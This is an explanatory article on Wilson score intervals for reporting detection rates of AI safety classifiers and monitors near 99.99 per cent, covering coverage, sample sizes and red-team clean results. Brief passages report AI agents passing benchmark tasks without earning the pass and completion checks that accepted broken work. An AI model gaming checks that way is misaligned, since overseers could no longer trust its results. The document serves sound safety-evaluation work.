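# Wilson score intervals for detection rates near 99.99 per cent, and when the bound is valid

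## What does a measured detection rate of 99.99 per cent refer to?

The Wilson score interval, which the American statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, gives a range of uncertainty around a measured proportion. AI researchers now use it to report the results of safety filters, some of which catch nearly every harmful example in their tests. They may report the share caught, say 99.99 per cent, along with the lower end of the Wilson interval, a slightly smaller figure that readers take as the filter's minimum performance. How far readers can rely on that figure depends on how the arithmetic behaves so close to 100 per cent, and on which of three things the percentage describes.

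Suppose a developer runs a detector on 100,000 harmful examples and it misses 10. A detector here means any classifier, filter or monitor that marks an input as harmful or not, and a miss is a harmful example that it does not mark as harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful examples that it does mark as harmful, in this case 99,990 out of 100,000, or 0.9999. Medical statisticians call this sensitivity and machine-learning researchers call it recall. When the detection rate is this close to one, the miss rate, in this case 1 in 10,000, is often easier to think about.

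A detector can have several stages. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic by reading the activations inside Claude, the company's language model. The probe uses little compute, and it passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. A detection rate for such a system has to cover both stages together. The classifier never sees a harmful exchange that the probe misses, so the whole system cannot catch a larger share of harmful exchanges than the probe does.

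### Why only harmful examples count

The 100,000 examples in the denominator are all harmful. If benign inputs were included, the figure would mostly reflect how rare harm is. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) has a test set of 6,998 pairs of prompts and responses, of which 3.56 per cent, or about 249, are harmful. A detector that marked nothing would classify 96.44 per cent of those pairs correctly but have a detection rate of zero. The effect grows as harm becomes rarer. If 9.9 million harmless inputs were added to the developer's 100,000 harmful ones, a detector that missed half of the harmful inputs but raised no false alarms would still be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

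*BanglaShield* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for prompts in Bangla, defines the "unsafe-as-safe rate" as the fraction of unsafe prompts that a guard labels safe. The detection rate is one minus this fraction, so it also covers only unsafe prompts.

Because the detection rate counts only harmful inputs, it does not measure false alarms. A detector that marked every input as harmful would score 1. Researchers therefore report a separate false-positive rate, whose denominator contains only benign inputs. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports both for a detector of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in text that a language model will read. The detector had a recall of 0.994 on 311 malicious items and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of 342 safe ones. The trade-off between detection and false alarms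 also occurs in products. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it chose a wide safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers, so they will continue to block some benign requests.

### The binomial model

Ten misses is what happened in one test. To get from there to a range of uncertainty, one needs a model of what else could have happened, and the usual choice is the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a run of coin tosses. Write n for the number of examples and q for the probability that the detector misses any one of them. The probability of exactly k misses is then

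P(k misses) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The formula holds under two conditions. Every example must have the same probability q of being missed, and the trials must be independent, so that a miss on one example does not change the chance of a miss on the next.

Random sampling gives every example the same probability q of being missed, even though some harmful requests are blatant and others are disguised. Many detectors always give the same answer to the same input, so they either catch a particular example or miss it, and the probability comes from the draw. If a detector would miss 1 in 10,000 of all the examples in a large source, then an example picked at random from that source has, before anyone looks at it, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one the detector misses. Without a random draw, or something close to one, it is hard to say what q is a probability of.

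Examples are not independent when they are variants of one another. If a corpus contains fifty rewordings of one request, a detector that misses one of them will probably miss others.

When both conditions hold, we can use the model to calculate how much results should vary between tests. With n = 100,000 and q = 0.0001, the average number of misses is nq = 10, and the standard deviation is √(nq(1 − q)), or about 3.2. About 96 per cent of repeated tests would have 4 to 16 misses. An unchanged detector could therefore have a measured rate of 0.99996 in one test and 0.99984 in another.

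### What the confidence in a confidence interval is

The developer knows the number of misses and must estimate q from it. Ten misses are most likely if the true miss rate is 10 in 100,000, but other rates are also plausible. A detector with a true miss rate of 5 in 100,000 would miss ten or more examples in about 3 per cent of such tests, and one with a true miss rate of 18 in 100,000 would miss ten or fewer about as often. A confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, and the ends of the Wilson interval are calculated using a normal approximation to the binomial.

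"Reasonably compatible" has a precise meaning, which comes from Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s. If people repeatedly calculate 95 per cent intervals in valid applications, then on average 95 per cent of those intervals will contain the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). Statisticians call this share the coverage. Suppose a thousand developers each draw a fresh 100,000 examples from the same source and test the same detector. Their counts of misses and their intervals will differ, but the true rate does not change, and about 950 of the intervals will contain it if the method achieves 95 per cent coverage. That intended 95 per cent is the nominal coverage. The actual coverage can be lower or higher, either because the method is approximate or because its assumptions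 do not hold.

The one interval that a developer publishes either contains the true rate or does not. Greenland and colleagues list the belief that it has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate among the common fallacies. Calculating such a probability also requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible each possible rate was before the test. The mistake is widespread even among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found that people often read confidence intervals as probability ranges for the true value. With detection rates, this mistake can lead readers to forget that the 95 per cent refers to repeated draws from some source, and so to forget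 to ask what the source was.

A two-sided 95 per cent interval allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, since the true rate may lie below or above the interval. A one-sided 95 per cent lower bound allows the whole 5 per cent at the lower end and sets no upper limit. The one-sided form is often the natural choice for a safety claim, because the concern is that the detector might be worse than claimed. Greenland and colleagues similarly consider a one-sided analysis appropriate when the practical question is whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one, as long as the analyst notes that the analysis is one-sided.

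With ten misses in 100,000, the difference is small. A true miss rate of 17 in 100,000 would produce ten or fewer misses about 5 per cent of the time, so a one-sided 95 per cent bound on the detection rate is near 0.99983. The lower end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval is near 0.99982. When that lower end is quoted alone as a floor, it is a one-sided bound at 97.5 per cent confidence, and a careful report states that level.

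Sample size matters far more. For the prompt-injection detector, the two-sided 95 per cent Wilson interval around 0.994 runs from 0.977 to 0.998. The same test had only six records in its "suspicious" class, and the detector recognised one of them, so the interval for that class runs from 0.030 to 0.564.

### Three rates behind one figure

A developer who announces "99.99 per cent" may have any of three rates in mind.

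The corpus rate is the detection rate on one fixed, finite set of examples, here the 100,000 in the test. The developer knows it as soon as the test ends. It is 0.9999, with no margin of error, because every example in the set went through the detector and anyone can count the misses. (A detector whose answers vary from run to run would leave some uncertainty even here.)

The superpopulation rate is the probability that the detector catches a fresh example from the source that supplied the 100,000. Statisticians use "superpopulation" to mean a larger source from which they assume a finite set was randomly drawn. The source may be hypothetical, such as all the prompts that a team of testers might have written under the same instructions. In the binomial model, this rate is 1 − q. The ten misses are evidence about the rate, but the developer does not know its true value. A rate of 0.99995 or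 0.99985 could also have produced ten misses.

The deployment rate is the detection rate on the harmful inputs that arrive in real use. The developer does not know this rate either, and the binomial model relates it to the test only if real inputs resemble random draws from the source of the test inputs.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a longer report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supports the distinction between corpus and superpopulation. It separates "benchmark accuracy", on the questions a benchmark contains, from "generalized accuracy", across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST's intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of language models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not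 in generalized accuracy. NIST also puts intervals around benchmark accuracy, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

Applying a measured detection rate to deployment depends on external validity, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as whether results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. The document comes from NAAIMES, a network through which nine countries and the European Union work on AI measurement. It deals mainly with tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards, but the definition applies to those too.

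The miss rate in deployment can be several times the superpopulation miss rate. Suppose the superpopulation detection rate is 0.9999, but 1 per cent of the harmful inputs in real use take a form that the source never produces, perhaps a language that none of the testers spoke. If the detector catches 95 per cent of those, its overall miss rate in deployment is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 6 in 10,000, which is six times the superpopulation miss rate.

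Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, tested automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. The checks wrongly accepted none of 209 pieces of deliberately broken work, which gave a Wilson 95 per cent upper limit of 1.8 per cent on the false-accept rate. But the researchers had used those same cases to repair the checks, so the zero mainly reflected the repairs. When they froze the checks and broke the work in new ways, the false-accept rate was 23.3 per cent.

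Learning about real traffic requires sampling it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a platform that draws a daily probability sample from its logs of what users saw and labels it with a language model. Such studies were slow, expensive and therefore infrequent when human reviewers did the labeling. Even with cheap labels, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 harmful inputs is hard to measure by sampling traffic. If 1 in 1,000 real inputs is harmful, the misses make up 1 in 10 million of all inputs, and a simple random sample of a million would probably contain none.

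### Why the fourth decimal matters

A detector with a detection rate of 0.9990 misses ten times as many harmful inputs as one with a rate of 0.9999. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the probability of failure. For 10 million harmful inputs, a detection rate of 0.9999 therefore leaves 1,000 expected misses, and a rate of 0.9990 leaves 10,000. By the same reasoning, according to the paper, models with comparable benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in failures at scale.

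Small tests cannot reliably separate the two detectors. On 1,000 harmful examples, the detector with a rate of 0.9999 would catch all of them about 90 per cent of the time, and the one with a rate of 0.9990 would do so about 37 per cent of the time. Telling them apart takes a much larger test set. On 100,000 examples, they would average 10 and 100 misses, and their miss counts would almost always differ clearly.

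However, a large test set gives a more precise estimate only for the source it was drawn from, and the number of misses in deployment depends on the deployment rate. In the calculation with the missing language, 10 million harmful inputs would produce about 6,000 misses, compared with the 1,000 calculated from the test result.

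## How does the Wilson lower bound work, and what does it give near 0.9999?

The Wilson interval comes from testing possible miss rates one at a time. After 10 misses in 100,000 harmful examples, the interval contains every miss rate at which 10 misses would not be surprising. The lower bound on the detection rate is one minus the highest miss rate in the interval.

*Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) presents a confidence interval as the set of parameter values that a hypothesis test does not reject. Different tests give different intervals, and the Wilson interval comes from the score test.

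### From the score test to the formula

Write x for the number of misses in n examples and q for a candidate miss rate. If q is the true rate, the observed share x/n varies from test to test around q, with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). The score test measures how far the result lies from the candidate in units of that standard deviation:

(x/n − q) / √(q(1 − q)/n)

It rejects the candidate if the distance is more than z in either direction. For a 95 per cent interval z is 1.96, because 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

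Take a candidate rate of 15 misses in 100,000. Tests would average 15 misses with a standard deviation of 3.87, so a result of 10 is 1.29 standard deviations low, and the candidate stays in. At 20 in 100,000 the standard deviation is 4.47 and the result is 2.24 standard deviations low, so the candidate goes out. The end of the interval lies between these two, at the rate where the distance is exactly 1.96. Squaring both sides gives the condition for that rate:

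(x/n − q)² = z² q(1 − q)/n

Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a NIST guide to testing instruments such as radiation detectors, starts from the same equation. The unknown q appears on both sides, and multiplying out gives a quadratic:

(n + z²) q² − (2x + z²) q + x²/n = 0

Its two solutions are the ends of the interval for the miss rate:

q = [x + z²/2 ± z√(x(1 − x/n) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

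The plus sign gives the upper limit on the miss rate, and the Wilson lower bound on the detection rate is one minus that limit. Counting detections instead of misses gives the same bound, since the equation does not change when each rate is replaced by one minus itself. With x = 10 and n = 100,000, the numerator is 10 + 1.92 + 6.49 = 18.41 and the denominator is 100,003.84. The upper limit on the miss rate is therefore 0.000184, and the lower bound on the detection rate is 0.999816.

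The midpoint of the interval is (x + z²/2)/(n + z²). This differs from the observed miss rate because it is the rate the developer would have measured with 1.92 extra misses and 1.92 extra detections. The extra misses matter much more than the extra detections, because the developer observed only ten misses and 99,990 detections. The statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull later proposed a simpler interval that adds two misses and two detections to the data and then applies the textbook formula.

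### What Wilson claimed

Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, objected to the usual statement that the true rate has some stated probability of lying within a range around the observed one. He argued that the true rate is fixed and the observed rate varies. The observed rate may fall near the true rate or, if the observer has had "hard luck", far from it. Wilson therefore stated the rule differently, saying that if the true rate lies outside the range, the chance of an observation as unlucky as this one is no more than a stated amount. Kinkhabwala (2018) quotes the argument at length in *Maximum Fidelity*.

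If the detector really misses more than 18.4 in 100,000 harmful examples, the chance of ten or fewer misses in the test was at most about 2.5 per cent.

Neyman's confidence interval came later, in the appendix of a 1934 paper on survey sampling, according to Utah State University's *Confidence Intervals*. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) gave limits for a proportion whose stated confidence is likewise a success rate over repeated samples. Wilson's claim is about how unlikely a single observation would be if the true rate lay outside the interval. In 1942 he wrote that he would hesitate to make the statement about repeated use, and in 1964, when Neyman credited him with the idea of confidence intervals, he replied, "I would make no such claim."

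The arithmetic is the same on either reading. Wilson ended the 1927 paper by noting that some phenomena vary more than the binomial formula allows, and suggested enlarging z in proportion when earlier experience shows this. If counts of misses were known to vary twice as much as the binomial model predicts, z would be 3.92, and the developer's lower bound would drop from 0.99982 to 0.99968.

### Why the Wald interval fails near one

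The formula in most introductory textbooks, which statisticians call the Wald interval, takes a shortcut. It calculates the standard deviation once, at the observed rate, and uses it for every candidate:

x/n ± z√((x/n)(1 − x/n)/n)

This does little harm in the middle of the range. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 264 of 300 positive texts, a recall of 0.88. The Wald interval is 0.843 to 0.917, and the Wilson interval is 0.838 to 0.912.

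When the detection rate is near one, the shortcut matters because the standard deviation changes quickly from one candidate to the next. It is 3.16 misses at the observed rate of 10 misses in 100,000, and 4.29 at 18.4 in 100,000. For a candidate of 17 in 100,000, the Wald calculation uses the standard deviation at the observed rate, which puts ten misses 2.21 standard deviations below 17, and rejects the candidate. With the standard deviation at 17, ten misses is only 1.70 standard deviations low, so the Wilson interval keeps the candidate. The Wald interval therefore stops too soon on the side that matters for safety, at 16.2 misses in 100,000.

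When a detector misses nothing, the observed variance is zero and the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at 100 per cent. This will happen often, since a detector with a true rate of 0.9999 has a 37 per cent chance of catching all of 10,000 harmful examples. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection meet some criterion, points out the same problem when a sample contains no match, because an interval from zero to zero would imply a certainty that the sample cannot support.

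The Wald interval is better with a single miss but still bad. For one miss in 10,000, its upper end is 1.0001, which is impossible for a detection rate, and its lower end is too high.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often nominal 95 per cent Wald intervals contain the true rate. For a true rate of 0.005, which they chose because small defect rates are common in industrial quality control, the share climbs slowly to 94.5 per cent at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2 per cent at 592. The drop occurs because a single observed event gives a Wald upper limit of just under 2.96 expected events, and 592 × 0.005 is 2.96. From that size on, the interval from a sample with one event misses the true rate, and such samples are common. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the same drop comes at about 29,600 examples, so a developer who tests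 on 30,000 is just past it, where coverage is low.

Textbooks usually warn that the Wald formula needs a minimum number of expected events, often five or ten. Brown and colleagues showed that its coverage can fall to 92.6 per cent even with ten or more expected events and a very large sample. The running example has just ten expected misses if its true rate is 0.9999.

Some AI researchers already avoid the formula for this reason. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measures how often AI agents pass benchmark tasks without earning the pass. It uses Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are small and many of its rates are close to zero.

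### Zero misses and the rule of three

Setting x = 0 in the Wilson formula leaves z²/(n + z²) as the upper limit on the miss rate, so the lower bound on the detection rate is

n/(n + z²)

or n/(n + 3.84) for a two-sided 95 per cent interval. A clean result on 10,000 examples gives 0.99962, and a clean result on 100,000 gives 0.99996.

O'Neill (2021), in *Mathematical Properties and Finite-Population Correction for the Wilson Score Interval*, points out the resemblance to the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on an event's rate at 3/n when the event has not occurred in n trials. The limit is the rate q at which n trials would produce no event 5 per cent of the time, since (1 − q)ⁿ equals 0.05 when q is about 3/n. The rule is well known in medicine. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), medical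 statisticians in the 1990s urged colleagues to report such limits for complications that had not yet occurred, because the absence of complications so far does not make the risk zero.

The 3 and the 3.84 correspond to different confidence levels. The rule of three gives a one-sided 95 per cent limit, while 3.84 comes from a two-sided 95 per cent interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent in each tail. A one-sided 95 per cent Wilson bound uses z = 1.645 and gives 2.71/n, which is slightly more optimistic than the rule of three's 3/n. They differ because the rule of three uses the binomial probability directly, while the Wilson formula uses a normal approximation to it. *SignalCount* uses a one-sided 90 per cent version of the rule of three, for which the constant is 2.3.

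The Wilson formula in Lu's guide has a misprint. With t standing for z²/n, it has t²/4 under the square root where t/4 belongs. For ten misses in 100,000, the error changes the bound only from 0.999816 to 0.999819. But with no misses, it halves the upper limit on the expected number of misses, from 3.84 to 1.92.

### The count of misses sets the precision

When misses are rare, 1 − x/n is almost exactly 1 and n + z² is almost exactly n. The formula then simplifies. Multiply the upper limit on the miss rate by n, and the result is an upper limit on the expected number of misses in a test of that size:

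x + z²/2 + z√(x + z²/4)

*FRCI* (2026), which documents a software package for confidence intervals, gives this expression as the score interval for the mean of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events and has one parameter, the expected count. For instruments that detect nearly everything, Lu recommends counting the failures, treating them as Poisson, and converting the result back to a detection rate. For ten misses in 100,000, the short formula and the full one differ by about a thousandth of a miss.

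Brown and colleagues use the same expression in their analysis of the Wald interval, but with the roles reversed. They put in the true expected count and get the range of observed counts whose Wald intervals contain it.

The short formula does not include the number of examples, n. The developer divides by n at the end to turn a limit on the count into a limit on the rate. Ten misses give a limit of 18.4 expected misses whether the test had 20,000 examples or 2 million. This table shows the results for an observed rate of 0.9999, with z = 1.96.

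| Misses / examples | Limit on expected misses | Wilson lower bound | Wald lower bound | Wald upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 10,000 | 5.7 | 0.99943 | 0.99970 | 1.00010 |
| 10 / 100,000 | 18.4 | 0.99982 | 0.99984 | 0.99996 |
| 100 / 1,000,000 | 121.6 | 0.99988 | 0.99988 | 0.99992 |

All three developers could announce 99.99 per cent, but the first has much weaker evidence for it than the third. One miss in 10,000 is still compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 6 in 10,000 under the Wilson bound, while the worst case is only about 3 in 10,000 under the Wald bound. By a hundred misses, the two methods differ only in the sixth decimal place.

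The differences look small because the detection rates are all close to one. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends judging the margin of error relative to the rare proportion, here the miss rate. With one miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is 5.7 times the observed rate. With ten misses it is 84 per cent above the observed rate, and with a hundred it is 22 per cent above. Bringing the limit within 10 per cent takes about 425 misses, which at a detection rate of 99.99 per cent requires more than four million harmful examples.

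Rounding can hide the gap between the bound and the observed rate. For 100 misses in a million, the bound is 0.999878, which to two decimal places is 99.99 per cent, the same as the observed rate. A lower bound should be rounded down, here to 99.98 per cent.

### How many examples a bound of 0.9999 takes

Developers may want to publish 0.9999 as the lower bound itself. The short formula gives the test size they need as the limit on the expected number of misses divided by 0.0001. With no misses, the limit is 3.84 and the exact requirement is 38,411 examples. The requirement rises to about 56,600 examples with one miss and about 184,100 with ten. A one-sided 95 per cent bound requires fewer examples, 27,053 with no misses.

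These figures give the test size at which a particular result would be good enough, but the chance of getting that result depends on the detector's true rate. For several test sizes, the next table gives the largest number of misses that keeps the lower end of the two-sided interval at 0.9999 or above, and the probability that each of three detectors would have no more misses than that.

| Harmful examples | Most misses allowed | True rate 0.9999 | True rate 0.99995 | True rate 0.99999 |
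|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,411 | 0 | 2.1% | 15% | 68% |
| 56,646 | 1 | 2.3% | 23% | 89% |
| 184,090 | 10 | 2.5% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 250,000 | 15 | 2.2% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 80 | 2.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A detector that misses 1 in 20,000 examples, half the rate the developer wants to rule out, needs about 250,000 test examples for an 80 per cent chance of reaching a lower bound of 0.9999. If it is tested on only 38,411, the minimum that can give that bound, it will fall short about six times in seven. A detector that misses 1 in 100,000 has a good chance of reaching the bound with fewer than 60,000 examples.

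The chance does not rise smoothly with the size of the test, because the number of misses allowed goes up in whole steps. For the detector at 0.99995, it first passes 80 per cent at 247,503 examples, where the allowance rises to 15. The expected number of misses then grows with the test while the allowance stays at 15, so the chance falls to 76 per cent just before the allowance reaches 16 at 259,919 examples. From about 272,300 examples it stays above 80 per cent. If the size can be chosen freely, it is better to pick one just after a step.

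There is a formula for planning such tests. Let q₀ be the miss rate to rule out and q₁ the detector's true miss rate. The result is good enough if the number of misses is at most about nq₀ − 1.96√(nq₀). In 80 per cent of tests the number will be below nq₁ + 0.84√(nq₁), since 80 per cent of a normal distribution lies below 0.84 standard deviations above its centre. Setting the two equal gives

√n = (1.96√q₀ + 0.84√q₁) / (q₀ − q₁)

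With q₀ = 0.0001 and q₁ = 0.00005, n is about 261,000, in the middle of the range found by exact counting. Some tests need many more examples because the difference q₀ − q₁ in the denominator is small. The formula gives about 85,000 examples for a true rate of 0.99998 and about 1.8 million for a true rate of 0.99992.

As the true rate approaches 0.9999 the requirement grows without limit, and at 0.9999 exactly no size of test is enough. The third column of the table shows this: the chance is about 2 per cent with 38,411 examples and about 2 per cent with a million. The reason lies in how the bound works. A lower bound of 0.9999 or more for a detector whose true rate is 0.9999 means that the bound has landed at or above the truth, and the method is designed to let that happen in only about 2.5 per cent of tests. (How closely it keeps to 2.5 per cent this near to one is a separate matter.)

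More examples bring the bound closer to the true rate, but from below. If such a detector missed exactly 1 in 10,000 each time, its bound would be 0.99982 on 100,000 examples, 0.99988 on a million and 0.99989 on ten million. So a developer who has measured 0.9999 and wants to publish 0.9999 as a guaranteed minimum has little to gain from a bigger test set, and would need to improve the detector or publish a lower minimum.

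### Clean results in red-team evaluations

Safety evaluations of AI models often find no harmful outputs, and readers can use the same arithmetic to judge how strong that evidence is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates what she calls the false-certification probability, which is the chance that a model with a true harmful-output rate of q produces no harmful outputs in n independent trials. Red-team testers try to draw harmful outputs from a model, so Kaur counts the model's failures rather than a filter's misses, but the formula is (1 − q)ⁿ in either case.

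A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1 per cent chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59.4 per cent chance on AdvBench, which has 520. Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight benchmarks in the paper has 2,100.

The figures are worse at the running example's miss rate of 1 in 10,000. The probability of a clean result is 94.9 per cent on 520 prompts, 81.1 per cent on 2,100 and 36.8 per cent on 10,000. It falls below 5 per cent only at 29,956 prompts, close to the 30,000 given by the rule of three. The Wilson bound requires 38,411 clean examples, which is a somewhat stricter version of the same test and leaves a probability of 2.1 per cent.

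Kaur still finds value in clean results. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to bring the false-certification probability under 5 per cent, and seven of the eight benchmarks have that many. She also measures how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates, one half the other. Shifting the odds tenfold in favour of 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000 takes 46,049 clean trials. By the same formula, 38,411 clean examples, the fewest that give a Wilson lower bound of 0.9999, shift those odds by a factor of 6.8. That is considerable evidence, but a sceptic who started at 20 to 1 against the better detector would still think the worse one more likely.

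The formula also gives a limit on what a fixed number of trials can show. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher of the two is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A detection rate of 0.99999, or 1 miss in 100,000, is already below that threshold. Kaur argues that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks of this kind and look for other evidence, or for tests that separate good systems from bad ones more sharply on each trial.

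When harm is rare, a single failure can provide more evidence than a clean result. If 520 prompts are again used to choose between a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and half that rate, one harmful output provides about 26 times as much evidence as none, and it favours the higher rate. This is consistent with the Wilson figures, in which the first miss adds more than 18,000 examples to the test size needed for a lower bound of 0.9999.

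These calculations all require the counts. Kaur looked at nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials. A reader told only that a detector catches 99.99 per cent cannot work out whether the Wilson bound is 0.99943 or 0.99988.

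## Does the bound keep its stated confidence so close to one?

The Wilson formula treats the number of misses as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when a test produces only a few. The actual coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval may therefore be higher or lower than 95 per cent, even if the binomial model holds exactly.

For detection rates near one, whether the bound keeps its stated confidence depends on which end of the interval a developer quotes. The best-known failure of the Wilson interval affects only the upper end. The lower end of the two-sided 95 per cent interval is slightly conservative, but the one-sided 95 per cent bound can be too optimistic.

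### Why coverage jumps

For a given detector and test size, each possible number of misses gives one interval. Coverage is the total probability of the miss counts whose intervals contain the true detection rate. As the test size grows, the probability of each count changes gradually, but coverage jumps whenever an interval's endpoint crosses the true rate, because that count then enters or leaves the total.

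A detector with a true rate of 0.9999, tested on 1,765 examples, has 0.1765 expected misses. It misses none in 83.8 per cent of such tests, and the resulting interval, from 0.9978 to 1, contains the true rate. With one miss, the interval runs from 0.9968 to 0.99989998, so it narrowly excludes 0.9999, and with more misses it lies lower still. Coverage is therefore 83.8 per cent. With 1,766 examples, the interval for one miss ends at 0.99990004 and contains the true rate, so coverage rises to 98.6 per cent.

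Brown and colleagues describe this dip as a general property of the Wilson interval. It occurs at 0.1765 expected events for any large sample, so a larger test only moves it to a lower miss rate. A higher confidence level does not remove it either. Coverage of the nominal 99 per cent interval dips to 88.9 per cent at 0.1174 expected events.

Any method that always gives the same interval for the same count has such jumps in coverage, though their size varies. The Wilson interval's dips get shallower as the expected count rises. According to Brown and colleagues, its coverage in large samples never falls below about 92 per cent when at least one event is expected, or below 93.6 per cent when at least five are.

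### The two ends err differently

The dip at 1,765 examples matters little for a safety claim. In every failure, the upper end of the interval is below the true rate, so the interval makes the detector look worse than it is. The lower end is still a correct minimum.

The next table shows the two kinds of error separately for a detector with a true rate of 0.9999. The lower end of the interval is wrong when it lands above the true rate, and the upper end is wrong when it lands below.

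| Harmful examples | Expected misses | Lower end too high | Upper end too low | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,765 | 0.1765 | never | 16.2% | 83.8% |
| 1,766 | 0.1766 | never | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 | never | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| 38,411 | 3.84 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 93.6% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 96.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 94.9% |

In the first three rows, the lower bound cannot exceed the true detection rate, because even a test with no misses gives an upper limit of 3.84 expected misses, which is more than the true expected number. Errors become possible at 38,411 examples, the smallest test that gives a bound of 0.9999 when there are no misses. The error rate there is 2.1 per cent, within the nominal 2.5 per cent.

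The error rate then falls as the test grows, because a result with no misses becomes less likely. It jumps again at 5.66 expected misses, where a single miss also gives a bound that is too high. The peaks rise slowly, from 2.1 per cent at zero misses to 2.3 per cent at one and 2.48 per cent at ten, and level off very close to 2.5 per cent.

The upper end is wrong more often than the lower because counts of rare events are skewed, with a long tail on the high side. Unusually high miss counts therefore occur more often than the normal curve predicts, and unusually low ones less often. Averaged over the jumps around ten expected misses, the lower end is wrong in about 1.6 per cent of tests and the upper end in about 3.4 per cent, which add up to the nominal 5 per cent. Brown and colleagues point out that the two-sided Wilson interval relies on this kind of cancellation, and that its ends are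 less accurate separately than together.

They also propose a repair for the dips. When there are one to three events, it replaces the faulty end of the interval with a limit calculated from the Poisson distribution. For one miss, the lower limit on the expected number of misses drops from 0.1765 to 0.051. With 1,765 examples, this raises the upper bound on the detection rate from 0.99990 to 0.99997. The lower bound on the detection rate stays the same, so a developer who publishes only that bound does not need the repair.

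### The one-sided bound

With the one-sided 95 per cent Wilson bound (z = 1.645), 27,053 examples with no misses are enough to publish a lower bound of 0.9999. But a detector with a true rate of 0.9999 would miss 2.706 of that many examples on average, and would miss none in e^(−2.706), or 6.7 per cent, of tests. The bound's actual confidence at that point is therefore 93.3 per cent, below the stated 95 per cent.

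Detection rates this close to one are the worst case for the bound. When fewer than 2.706 misses are expected, the bound is never too high. Just above that point, it is too high in 6.7 per cent of tests. This error rate falls to 1.1 per cent as expected misses rise, then jumps to 6.2 per cent when a test with one miss also gives a bound that is too high. The error rate still peaks at 5.6 per cent when a test with ten misses does so. Between the peaks, the bound is often cautious. For a detector with a true rate of 0.9999 tested on 100,000 examples, it is too high in 2.9 per cent of tests, and the error rate averages about 4 per cent over the jumps near that point.

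An approximation for the height of the peaks shows why the two-sided lower end does better. Write λ for the expected number of misses, α for the error allowed at that end, and φ(z) for the height of the normal curve at z. The peak error is then about

α + [φ(z)/√λ] × [1/2 − (z² − 1)/6]

The 1/2 arises because misses come in whole numbers, and it raises the peaks. The second term in the bracket comes from skewness and lowers them. The two terms are equal at z = 2, so they nearly cancel at the lower end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval, which uses 1.96. At 1.645 the skewness term offsets only a little more than half of the 1/2. The excess over 5 per cent shrinks in proportion to 1/√λ, so bringing the peak down to 5.1 per cent takes roughly 500 expected misses, or five million examples at a detection rate of 0.9999.

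Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared the exact coverage of ten methods for one-sided 95 per cent bounds, using samples of 30 and true proportions from 0.001 to 0.999. For true proportions near one, the Wilson lower bound's coverage was above 95 per cent on the whole, which fits the 4 per cent average above.

They preferred two methods that correct explicitly for skewness, one of their own and one by the statistician Tony Cai. Both had close to 95 per cent coverage almost everywhere, but coverage was lowest at high proportions, where it fell to 90.1 per cent for their own method and 88 per cent for Cai's.

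Those dips fall just where a developer with a clean test would be working. When misses are rare, Cai's upper limit on the expected number of misses is

x + z²/3 + 1/6 + z√(x + z²/18 + 7/36)

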